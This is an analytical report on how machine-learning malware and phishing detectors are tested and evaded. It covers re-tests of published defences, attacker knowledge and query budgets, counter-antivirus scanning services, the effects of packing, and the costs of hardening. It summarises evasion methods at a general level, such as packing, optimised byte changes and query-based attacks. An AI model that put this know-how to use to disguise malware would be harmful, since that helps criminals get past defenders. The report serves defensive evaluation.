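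A vendor can also test its detector before release, while outsiders usually get access only afterwards, when customers already depend on it. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, argues that developers need to harden models before putting them into production. Early testing lets a vendor fix a weakness before any customer is exposed to it, and the vendor can then repeat the same attack on every new version to check that the weakness hasn't returned. CrowdStrike's automated system makes these repeat tests easy, and because it generates working programs, the company can run them against the software it installs on customers' machines.

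Automation is less useful for finding new weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) conclude in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to the defence it targets. A vendor that runs millions of automated attacks still needs people to study its latest defence and work out how to beat it.

The most valuable thing an insider can measure may be whether a fix helps and what it makes worse. Kaspersky found that two published defences didn't protect its network. Li and colleagues found that extending their training against the black-box attack to older malware lowered the attack's success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%. The extra training also reduced malware detection by 32–44% and made training take about 77 times as long, so a vendor that measured only resistance to attack would have chosen the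 worse detector.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

Even people who are trying to break their own work find it difficult to measure a fix well. The clearest evidence comes from academic research, where developers often publish their defences and code and other researchers then attack them. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims have to progress this way, through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do.

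Most early re-tests involved image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade all ten methods they examined for detecting altered inputs. Athalye and colleagues then studied nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. They defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's developers had set for the attacker. Seven of the nine had seemed strong because they made the usual attacks malfunction without fixing the underlying weakness.

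Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences that their developers had tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they re-tested thirteen recent defences, they reduced the accuracy of every one below what its developers had reported. They contacted all the developers. All but one group replied, and everyone who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

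The developers of these defences had complete access to their own systems, and almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues beat the defences with known techniques, using attacks that were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. A common mistake among the developers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Vendors can make the same mistake when they test a new detector with a library of old attacks.

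All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested failed, but this doesn't show that every defence fails. If the thirteen had been a random sample, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of such defences would fail a re-test. That estimate doesn't apply here because the researchers picked defences that illustrated different ideas. However, they chose them before knowing the results and reported every case, so they weren't simply collecting failures.

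Some defences have held up better. Athalye and colleagues attacked a model built with one form of adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked examples. The model still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, and the results didn't contradict its developers' claims. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive testing, but that it doesn't protect against other kinds of attack, becomes harder to apply as models grow and makes them less accurate on ordinary inputs.

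### Re-tests of malware defences

Researchers have found similar problems in malware detection. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) re-tested a hardened detector for Android apps by altering real apps. Hardening forced the attacker to change more of the features the detector used, but the finished apps differed little from those that fooled the ordinary version, and evasion remained practical. Demetrio and colleagues developed new attacks on Windows detectors and evaded some models that earlier attacks hadn't affected.

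The largest reversal among these cases comes from Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. They examined an Android defence that pairs a hardened detector with a second network trained to recognise altered apps. In an earlier evaluation, none of 15 attacks had succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. The re-test gave very different results depending on the attack:

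| Attacker | Changes allowed | Malware that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the second network | No limit | 3% |
| Aware of it, using the weakest of seven attacks | No limit | 37% |
| Aware of it, using the strongest attack | Up to 10 features | 36% |
| Aware of it, using the strongest attack | No limit | 95% |

With 3,104 malicious apps in the test, the 3% figure has a margin of sampling error of less than one percentage point. A developer who had run only that test could have reported a precise figure that was off by more than 90 percentage points for a better-informed attacker.

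The 95% is a worst case, because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the attacker full knowledge of both networks and changed the features that describe each app without building and running the altered apps. The defence did make evasion harder, though by much less than the earlier evaluation had suggested. When the attacker could change at most ten features, 95% of malware evaded an ordinary network and 36% evaded the hardened pair. The defence also raised the false positive rate from 3.1% to 10.4%.

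## How much does the attacker need to know?

The lowest and highest results of the Android re-test, 3% and 95%, are for the same defence, and much of the gap comes from what the attacker knew. A vendor can therefore make the same detector look strong or weak by assuming a different attacker.

Knowing the model mainly reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs. With a full copy, an attacker can compute the gradient, as Kaspersky did, to find which small changes will lower the model's score most. An attacker without a copy has to find those changes by trial and error. When Nasr and colleagues considered such an attacker in their Gmail study, they kept most of their white-box method but replaced the gradient with random choices.

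A white-box test may exaggerate the danger from ordinary criminals, who usually have no copy of the model and may not know how to use one. A black-box test that stops early may understate the danger, because 50 failed attempts are weak evidence that an attacker willing to make 50,000 would also fail.

### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about outsiders' access to their systems. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. But 34.6% said outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could also obtain the model.

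About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries and about 16% set no limit, while only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Most of the published black-box attacks in the comparison (8 of 11) needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume unrealistic query budgets. However, those attacks would also fit within the limits of the roughly 24% of respondents who allowed at least 1,000 queries, including those who set no limit.

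The survey covered AI systems of all kinds, and only 13.7% of respondents worked for cybersecurity companies. It also relied on what respondents knew about access to their systems, so it could miss cases where someone had extracted a model from installed software.

An attacker's access also differs between kinds of detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that white-box attacks are unrealistic against detectors that watch a company's network traffic, because outsiders can't inspect these systems and the systems aren't built to answer outsiders' queries. This is plausible for a detector inside someone else's network, but it doesn't apply to antivirus software, since anyone can get a copy and scan files on their own computer.

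### Does hiding the model protect it?

A vendor that keeps its model on its own servers prevents attackers from getting a copy. But Kaspersky explains that the product usually still has to compute the features on the customer's machine, where an attacker can study them, because the law restricts which files the product may send to the vendor and sending every file would create too much traffic.

Kaspersky's gray-box attack worked about as well as its white-box one, so moving the model to the cloud seems to create more work for attackers but do little to stop determined ones. Kaspersky did not test the setup it considers hardest to attack, in which the vendor's servers also compute the features.

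Another Kaspersky publication, *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won*, gives some idea of what happens when the features are secret too. It describes the company's 2021 entry in MLSEC, a contest in evading machine-learning detectors. For the malware part, Kaspersky's experts reused the approach from their own study, but they had to guess which features the other contestants' detectors used. They trained a substitute model on the public *EMBER* data and altered malicious files to fool it. The altered files also worked well against other models the team had trained on the same data, including some with completely different designs. But five of the six contest detectors still flagged them, and the sixth was a poor detector that almost any change could confuse.

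The team then investigated which features seemed to matter and found reliable ways to evade four of the six detectors, but no consistent method for the other two. A wrong guess about the features therefore made the attack much less effective at first, but more work recovered much of the loss. The comparison is imperfect because some contest detectors may have had rules that cancelled out the kind of change the team was making. Several also flagged ordinary programs as malicious, and the one that won the defensive part flagged most of the clean files the team tried. Such a detector is hard to evade partly because it flags so much, and no vendor could sell it.

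Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. A key is a better secret than a model because its owner can replace it if it leaks, and because every verdict from a detector reveals a little about the model.

### Verdicts for sale

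For years, criminals have been able to pay counter-antivirus services to scan a file with many companies' products and report which ones flag it. VirusTotal offers a similar service, but it shares files with security companies, which can then learn to detect them. Counter-antivirus services promise not to share anything.

Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* describes one of the largest counter-antivirus services, which opened in 2009 and closed in 2017 after its two main suspects were arrested. Scan4You charged $30 a month for 100,000 scans, or 15 cents for a single scan. In Trend Micro's 2018 experiment, an attacker who saw only verdicts succeeded with about one altered file in 500. At Scan4You's monthly rate, 500 scans cost 15 cents. The comparison is rough because the experiment covered only one system and a criminal may want to get past dozens of products at once. Still, the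 price of verdicts can't have deterred many people.

The promise of privacy was only partly true, because Scan4You also let customers check whether security products had blocked a web address, and some of those checks went to Trend Micro's servers, where the company could follow them. In this case, running part of its product in the cloud helped Trend Micro by revealing the criminals' tests.

On 27 May 2025, US authorities working with Finnish and Dutch police seized a newer service, taking four web domains and the server behind them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the operation in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025). The sites offered counter-antivirus scans and "crypting", which disguises malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to detect. Investigators had made undercover purchases and concluded that the services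 were designed for crime. Court documents also allege that email addresses and other data connect the services to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment.

The statement does not name the service, but CyberScoop (2025) identifies it as AVCheck, and SecurityWeek's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* describes it as one of the largest of its kind in the world. The Justice Department gives no figures for customers or scans, and no estimate of how often malware tested there later evaded a product. The case is good evidence that criminals want verdicts before they release malware, but it can't show how much the verdicts help them.

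In *Operation Endgame Disrupts AVCheck Forces Threat Actors to Seek Alternatives*, eSentire, a security company, lists five services similar to AVCheck that it says criminals were actively using after the seizure. One of them had advertised on a hacking forum on 14 May, 13 days before AVCheck went offline. A seller of crypting software used a scan from that service as advertising, because only one of 40 products had flagged the disguised sample.

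eSentire doesn't report how many of AVCheck's customers moved. After Scan4You closed, Trend Micro saw no large increase in web-address checks from the main surviving rival, and concluded that most customers had given up on such services. But it could only see checks that reached its own servers. A customer who scanned only files, or who moved to a service that Trend Micro couldn't observe, would have looked like one who had stopped.

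### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Cheap verdicts matter because small chances add up. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 2% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
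| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker can offset a tenfold improvement in the detector by running roughly ten times as many scans. If each scan costs a small fraction of a cent, the extra scans cost much less than the improvement.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose 2% of tricks always beat a detector and the other 98% never do. An attacker who picks one trick and repeats it 100 times still has only a 2% chance of success. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) reports that the organisers of the contest's phishing part thought a trick would probably beat a detector on every web page or on none, so they built a series of progressively harder detectors to keep the contest interesting.

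An attacker who sees the result of each attempt can use it to choose the next one. This is why Trend Micro's success rate rose so sharply after the first success.

The defender can react too. A limit on attempts caps *k*, so an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt and only ten attempts succeeds about 18% of the time. Monitoring works differently. Let *q* be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out, and suppose the attacker continues until one or the other happens. The overall chance of success, *S*, is the chance of succeeding immediately plus the chance of failing, staying in and succeeding later:

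*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*, so *S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* at 2% and *q* at 10%, *S* is about 17%, however patient the attacker is. But an attacker who can use ten separate identities, with the same odds each time, has about an 84% chance of getting through at least once. Monitoring is therefore much less useful if new accounts are easy to get.

Facebook's defence against spam is meant to address both problems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes its four layers. The first looks for automated activity and so blocks attackers who query the system repeatedly in a short time. The second looks for fake and stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that differs from a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, with the sort of model that researchers usually attack. A spammer who gets blocked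 typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions. One co-author worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, which explains the level of detail. The paper gives no figures for how often spammers get through.

Every attempt to post on Facebook passes through Facebook, but an antivirus vendor can't limit or even count scans on a private copy of its product that doesn't report back. The vendor may not be able to react until the malware is already in use. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce an online discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if somebody used them at scale. This is a vendor's prediction about its own product, and even if it is right, a few hours may be enough for an attacker with one valuable target.

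### What 320 queries could do

An attacker with enough skill may not need many attempts. In the phishing part of the 2021 MLSEC contest, participants received ten fake phishing pages and had to get each one past seven detectors without changing how the page looked. They couldn't see inside the detectors, but every query returned an exact score. Each page that beat a detector earned one point, so the maximum was 70. Fewer queries broke ties. Four of the nine participants got every page past every detector, and the last-placed one made far more queries than anybody else:

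| Place | Queries | Points out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 70 |
| 2nd | 343 | 70 |
| 3rd | 608 | 70 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 70 |
| 9th | 110,222 | 3 |

Checking all ten pages against all seven detectors once took 70 queries, and the winners used fewer than five times that many. CUJO AI, which supplied the detectors, had needed about 5,000 queries to get a perfect score in its own tests, even though its testers knew something about how the system worked. A vendor that treated its testers' query count as the minimum for an attacker would have set that minimum about 15 times too high.

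The winners were two data scientists from Kaspersky, and third place went to one person working alone. In slides from a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues say both entrants relied only on their expertise in the subject. In their own account, the winners also credit "pure chance". They had considered copying the detectors by collecting many scores, but that would have used too many queries to win.

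Query counts leave out the human work. The third-placed contestant finished in 12 days. The winning pair submitted their last pages on day 42, so they may have spent up to 84 working days between them, seven times as many, to use 288 fewer queries. They made their first submission on day 31, and nobody outside the team knows how much work they did before that. A public leaderboard also showed them the number to beat, which gave them a reason to limit their queries that a criminal wouldn't have. With unlimited scans for sale, the fourth-placed team's method, which probably relied on automation, might well be the cheapest of the four.

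Expertise can also be built into a program. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) combines 14 kinds of change that preserve a phishing page's appearance and function with an automated search, and completely evades a set of detectors from earlier academic research with 30 queries. Neither result gives a query count for a commercial product. The contest's detectors judged only a page's HTML, and Kaspersky points out that real products don't rely on that alone. But these results do show that a black-box test's query limit can't establish much about a detector's robustness, because a detector that survives 1,000 poorly chosen queries may fail after 30 well-chosen ones.

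### Defences that stop only the poorly informed

In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge still have value, because such attackers are more common. For example, if 95% of attacks come from people who know little about the detector, a defence that stops 90% of those attacks and none of the others stops about 86% of the total.

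A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that attackers with complete knowledge are rare. The reviewer wrote that it is reasonable to assume attackers can only submit queries, but unreasonable to count on them not knowing what the defence is. The researchers accepted this and replied that a defence against a likely attacker can be useful in practice, and that it was unfair to reject research simply because it assumed an attacker without perfect knowledge.

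In an earlier MLSEC contest, held in 2020, the winning malware detector stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. It included a layer meant to cope with attackers who query it repeatedly. But the winning attacker, who also had no access to the detectors' internals, used a simple, well-known technique to get all of their samples past it and every other detector.

How much this matters outside a contest depends on whether the best attackers share their methods. Crypting services sell them, so a criminal who knows nothing about detectors can buy malware that someone more skilled has disguised and checked against dozens of products. A vendor that treats this buyer as poorly informed will overestimate its defence.

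## Do criminals use the attacks that vendors test?

Criminals do try to get past detectors, and customers of services like AVCheck tested their malware against them before releasing it. But the methods in public evidence are mostly old and general, such as packing a program or building a web page unlike any the detector has seen, while many of the attacks that vendors and academics test are small changes computed to fool one particular model. Nobody has publicly shown a criminal using that kind of attack, although it would be hard to notice.

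### Phishing pages that left a detector unsure

Apruzzese and colleagues made the best-known attempt to check whether criminals use these attacks. At a research seminar in July 2022, they kept hearing from people in industry that "real attackers guess". They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or inputs optimised to fool a model. They then asked a well-known security company for data from the deep learning detector it uses against phishing websites.

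In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages scored so close to the detector's threshold that human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks that could still evade a modern system.

This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The 9,000 pages include only those the detector couldn't classify confidently. If an attacker had optimised a page until the detector confidently classified it as benign, no expert would have reviewed it. A page optimised only until the verdict changed would probably have been included, so the study is better evidence about that kind of attack. A small subset also can't rule out a rare method. Finding no optimised pages among 100, for example, would still be compatible with 3%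 of pages being optimised. And a finished page doesn't show how it was made, since an automated search can also produce an old trick.

On one of their last slides, Apruzzese and colleagues return to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) partly avoids the selection problem because its researchers examined 6,000 outright detection failures by hand. Some of the detectors they studied use the logo on a phishing page to identify the brand it imitates, so a phisher could defeat them without any machine learning by leaving the logo out. The researchers conclude that phishers may well design pages to attack detectors directly, but that they use relatively simple strategies.

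In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the claim that there is no concrete evidence that real attacks use gradients, applying it to network intrusion detectors. The paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim, so it isn't an independent finding.

### How much software is packed

Packing is the old trick with the most evidence of use in malicious programs. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports data from a security vendor on files it analysed for customers worldwide from 2015 to 2018. About 75% of the malware was packed, as were up to 50% of the benign files. The paper also cites a study of 3 million downloads from 2014, which found known packing tools in 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign ones. Packing alone is therefore weak evidence that a file is harmful.

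Later studies give much lower figures for malware. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) identified packing or similar protection in 22% of its malware, which was collected in 2021 and 2022. In *EMBER2024*, whose files date from 2023 and 2024, only about 6% of malicious files carry the name of a packing tool.

The researchers looked for packing in different ways, so these figures don't show that it has become rarer. The vendor ran files in a sandbox and watched for code that unpacked itself. Dambra and colleagues searched for signatures of known packing tools, and Joyce and colleagues relied on the names that antivirus products gave to each file. Both later methods miss packing done with a tool that a criminal has written or customised. Aghakhani and colleagues found that signatures matched a known tool in only 7,582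 of 33,681 packed malicious files in their main collection, or about 23%. They also inspected 20 malicious files in which none of their tools had recognised packing, and found that 18 were packed.

### What packing does to a static detector

Aghakhani and colleagues then tested how packing affects detectors that use static analysis. They made about 341,000 packed copies of 50,724 real programs with nine widely used packing tools and one of their own. They mainly report results for a detector built from many decision trees, which did best in most of their experiments.

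When they trained this detector on packed malware and unpacked benign files, it wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed benign files, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones, because it had partly learned to detect packing. In a more extreme version, they packed the benign training files with four of the packing tools and the malware with the other five, then swapped the tools for the test. The detector was right at most 12.6% of the time, much worse than a coin flip, because it had learned which tools went with which label.

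Better training data helped a great deal. When benign and malicious files were spread evenly over the same nine packing tools, a detector trained only on packed files missed about 11% of malware and wrongly flagged about 12% of benign files. The researchers had expected worse results. Packing tools often leave parts of the original file readable, such as details of how the developer built it. These parts can help separate malicious from benign files, even though they don't describe what the program does.

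The improvement didn't carry over well to packing the detector hadn't seen. A detector trained on the laboratory-packed files missed about 42% of real packed malware and wrongly flagged 7% of real packed benign files. When the researchers instead left one of the nine tools out of training and tested on files packed with it, the problem was mostly false alarms. The false positive rate ranged from 5% to 83% depending on the tool, but the detector never missed more than 5% of the malware. A vendor therefore can't assume that unfamiliar packing will always cause the same kind of error.

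The tool the researchers wrote themselves encrypts the entire original program. Their detector still classified 73% of these files correctly, but mainly because the benign programs in the collection happened to be larger. When they removed the features based on file size and randomness and reselected the others, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. More training data can't fix this, because the encryption hides the program's contents from a static detector.

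### Products that flagged packing, and products that missed it

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed files to VirusTotal and studied the verdicts of six commercial engines that their companies or VirusTotal described as using machine learning and only static features. For each packing tool, they sent 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign files, depending on the engine and the tool.

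The engines also flagged between 66% and 91% of the malware. For every engine and every tool, the share of benign files flagged was within two percentage points of the share of malware flagged, so the verdict on a packed file gave almost no information about whether the file was malicious. The researchers conclude that the engines were detecting packing instead of malware.

Customers might have seen fewer false alarms, because the engines on VirusTotal may differ from the full products that customers install, and the packed copies were new files with no reputation for a cloud service to look up. The results are also more than seven years old. But they show that a vendor can catch most packed malware in a way that harms the people who make and use legitimate packed software.

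A slightly earlier comparison, *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), found products making the opposite mistake. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues packed about 80,000 test files with one common tool. They scanned the files before and after packing with two machine-learning models and four antivirus products. Licence terms prevented them from naming the antivirus products.

| Detector | Benign files flagged, before packing | Benign files flagged, after packing | Malware missed, before packing | Malware missed, after packing |
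|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using short byte sequences | 7.9% | 25.2% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Neural network | 9.3% | 31.9% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Product 1 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 39.2% |
| Product 2 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
| Product 3 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| Product 4 | 6.2% | 6.6% | 8.1% | 4.8% |

Packing made the machine-learning models more likely to flag benign files, but it hid malware from three of the four products. The fourth probably unpacked the files before classifying them. The two studies probably found opposite errors because Fleshman and colleagues deliberately avoided products advertised as mainly based on machine learning, whereas Aghakhani and colleagues looked for them. A signature fails when packing hides the code it is meant to match, while a model trained mostly on packed malware uses packing itself as a sign of malware. Fleshman and colleagues also switched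 off cloud features that might have uploaded their files, so the products might do better in normal use.

The evidence doesn't fully support the claim by Raff and colleagues, who cite Aghakhani and colleagues, that it is easier to "evade all modern anti-virus systems" by packing than by attacking the model. Each of the six engines still flagged about two-thirds or more of the packed malware, and packing made malware easier for one of the four products to catch. But packing takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the model, and a criminal who customises it may evade detection much more often than one who uses a common tool.

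### Why another study found almost no effect

Dambra and colleagues' results seem to contradict all this, because their static detector did about as well on malware families in which packing was common as on those in which it was rare. (A family is a group of malicious programs that share an origin or code.) They trained detectors on 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign files. The correlation between a family's packing rate and the detector's accuracy was 0.015, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. When the task was to name the family, the correlation was 0.0001.

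Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Dambra and colleagues trained and tested on files from the same families, so the packing tools in the test files had usually appeared in the training files too. Aghakhani and colleagues also got fairly good results under those conditions, and their 42% miss rate came from testing on packing that the detector had not been trained on.

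The correlation also covers only malware. A detector that treated every packed file as malicious would catch packed malware very well, and its mistakes would appear only as false alarms on packed benign files. Dambra and colleagues probably had few benign files that could have revealed this, because they left out any file that more than three antivirus products flagged. When Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 ordinary Windows programs with one commercial tool, more than ten products flagged 564 of them, so the filter would have removed nearly all such files.

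Finally, Dambra and colleagues could recognise only known packing tools. A family they recorded as unpacked may have used custom packing in every file, and such mistakes push a correlation towards zero. They say that their 22% is a lower bound, and that some of the families they found hardest to detect may have used packing they didn't recognise.

Dambra and colleagues found that when files were packed, their detector relied more on raw byte sequences and much less on program instructions, which packing mostly hides. This fits the other team's earlier finding that static detectors use whatever the packing tool leaves behind.

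To examine this reliance further, Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained a neural network on the real files that Aghakhani and colleagues had collected, varying the share of benign files that were packed from none to all. They then approximated the network with a simple decision tree to find the features that mattered most, and examined each one by hand. Between 85% and 90% of these features reflected packing, details of the file format or scraps of text rather than malicious behaviour. Such features dominated even when every training file was packed. The classification of features depends on the researchers' judgement, and because the data date from 2017, the results are better evidence about how such models learn than about today's malware.

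Unfamiliar malware seems to be a bigger problem for static detectors than familiar packing. The static detector that Dambra and colleagues built caught 81.5% of the malware from families absent from training. A detector that used behaviour recorded in a sandbox caught 89.8%, although it had been less accurate than the static detector on familiar families.

### Malware that every product missed at first

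*EMBER2024* provides more recent evidence of what gets past detectors. It includes 6,315 hard files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. Such files seem to be uncommon. Joyce and colleagues drew on all 64 weeks of their collection to make the set as large as possible, but found only about 100 a week.

Their own detector caught 94.5% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They don't report the equivalent figure for the hard files, but another of their measures allows a comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix of benign and malicious files in a test. In the ordinary test, the detector gave a randomly chosen benign file a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one about 0.3% of the time. With the hard files, it did so 4.6% of the time, about 15 times as often.

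Detectors trained on a single type of file had a 1.3% chance of ranking the two files wrongly for programs built on Microsoft's .NET platform, 5% for 64-bit Windows programs and 9% for Android apps.

Joyce and colleagues don't say how the files escaped detection. Some may have used new packing, belonged to new families, or been optimised against a particular product. Their makers can't have tuned them to the *EMBER2024* detector, which didn't exist yet, but it still performed poorly on them. Changes optimised against one model often don't work well against others, so many of these files were probably just unlike earlier malware. However, this is an inference from how the files behaved as a group, and it doesn't rule out optimised attacks on individual products.

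### Why test attacks that criminals may not use?

Researchers who study small, optimised changes usually want to know how little an attacker would have to change in the worst case, rather than what criminals will do next. Demetrio and colleagues judge their attacks by how often they succeed and how much material they add to a file. They evaded most of the detectors they tested by changing roughly 2% of a file's bytes. If such a small change is enough, the detector depends on something an attacker can easily alter, whether or not anyone is altering it yet.

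Besides packing, Fleshman and colleagues made up to ten random, harmless edits to each of 1,000 malicious files. Between 130 and 783 of the files got past each antivirus product, while 20 got past a neural network and 3 got past another machine-learning model. In another test, they overwrote the most telling part of each file with material from benign programs, which also barely affected the two models. They concluded that machine learning might be more robust than the antivirus products, and that adding bytes from benign programs wasn't enough to evade it.

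Two years later, Demetrio and colleagues tried a range of optimised attacks on a neural network of the same design, trained on different data, and all of them worked well. Aghakhani and colleagues also succeeded with material from benign programs once they chose it to suit their detector. They altered 2,494 malicious files that the detector had caught, and 2,483 of them escaped. In 1,966 cases they could make the detector more than 90% confident in its wrong answer, so a review of uncertain cases would have missed those files. A vendor that had tested the neural network only with random edits would have thought it nearly immune.

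Apruzzese and colleagues don't dismiss this research either, and their slides twice add the disclaimer that its findings are "still significant". But they object that researchers ignore how much money and effort attacks take. They reviewed 1,549 papers from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort.

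A test can also include both kinds of attack. Košťál and Jureček review early evasion experiments in which packing was the most consistently effective change available to the program. The samples that CrowdStrike generates for training combine many kinds of alteration. Crude changes can even be the better test of a commercial product. After training on a public detector, the program mentioned earlier fooled commercial products only about 2% of the time. When it chose its changes at random, it fooled them 11.7% of the time.

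None of the vendor results described earlier includes a detection rate for packed malware or a false positive rate for packed benign software. Vendors could easily measure both rates, since they already have large collections of both kinds of file. Customers would then learn how well a detector handles packing, which criminals are known to use, whereas a success rate for optimised changes covers a method that criminals may not use.

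### When is hardening worth its cost?

An attack's frequency affects whether a vendor should harden its detector against it. Under Raff and colleagues' break-even rule, hardening is worthwhile only if the accuracy it loses, *z*, is smaller than *Ap*, the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. In the earlier example, with 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the limit was 0.95 percentage points.

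In the rule, *p* should include only the attacks that hardening would stop. Suppose 1% of files are disguised malware, but criminals optimised only one in a hundred of those against the model. Hardening that works only against optimised changes then has a *p* of 0.01%, and is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.0095 of a percentage point. If the rest are disguised by packing, the vendor would do better to spend its money on unpacking files or monitoring what they do when run.

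To drop the rule's assumption that all errors cost the same, let *r* be the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. If an ordinary error costs 1, the expected cost per input is

ordinary model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *rp*

hardened model: (1 − *p* + *rp*)(1 − *A* + *z*)

The hardened model is cheaper when

*z* < *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

With *r* = 1, this reduces to *z* < *Ap*. With the same 95% accuracy and 1% of attacks, the acceptable loss rises quickly as attacks become more expensive:

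| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.95 percentage points |
| 10 times | 8.7 percentage points |
| 100 times | 47.7 percentage points |

A vendor could justify almost any decision with this formula by choosing a suitable *r*, so a claim that hardening is or isn't worthwhile is of little use without the costs it is based on.

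The formula still assumes that every attack evades the ordinary model and that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. Real defences rarely do so well. In the Android re-test by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, hardening stopped 59 more of every 100 attacks that changed at most ten features, but it wrongly flagged about 7 more of every 100 benign apps. If we weight all errors equally and ignore ordinary malware, hardening would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than about 11% of inputs.

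Accuracy is also a poor measure for an antivirus product, because it counts a false alarm and a missed attack equally. Nearly all the files the product scans are benign. If a 0.95-percentage-point loss in accuracy consisted entirely of false alarms, the product would wrongly flag about 950 more files in every 100,000. Kaspersky allowed one in 100,000 in its own study. A vendor with that standard would have to reject the hardened model, even though it breaks even under the simple rule.

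Hardening a model can also be expensive. Raff and colleagues estimate that it can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. If the extra cost is *D*, each error costs *c* and the model will judge *N* files, hardening is worthwhile when *cN*(*Ap* − *z*) is greater than *D*. Suppose a model will judge 10 million files and hardening lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point. With the earlier values of *A* and *p*, the hardened model makes 45,000 fewer errors. If hardening costs an extra $1 million, it is worthwhile only if each error costs more than about $22.

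*p* is the hardest value to find. Raff and colleagues suggest that companies regularly and thoroughly check a random sample of their model's verdicts. By the rule of three, finding no attacks in 300 checks would suggest that *p* is at most about 1%. But the checkers must be able to recognise an attack, and the phishing study shows how difficult it is to tell an optimised page from one that merely looks odd.

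Raff and colleagues advise most companies against hardening their models. They consider white-box evasion impractical because an attacker with that much access usually has easier ways to do harm, but they consider gray-box and black-box evasion realistic. They make an exception to their advice for models installed on users' machines, where a motivated attacker can take the software apart. Their example is Cylance's antivirus product, for which they consider hardening one of the few workable remedies. Their general advice therefore applies least to the companies whose tests this report describes.

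The rule also treats *p* as fixed, but criminals can change their methods. If they avoid optimised attacks because packing is easier, they will have a reason to switch once a vendor gets much better at judging packed files. A low *p* measured before that improvement might not hold afterwards.

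## What did outsiders find when they tested the products?

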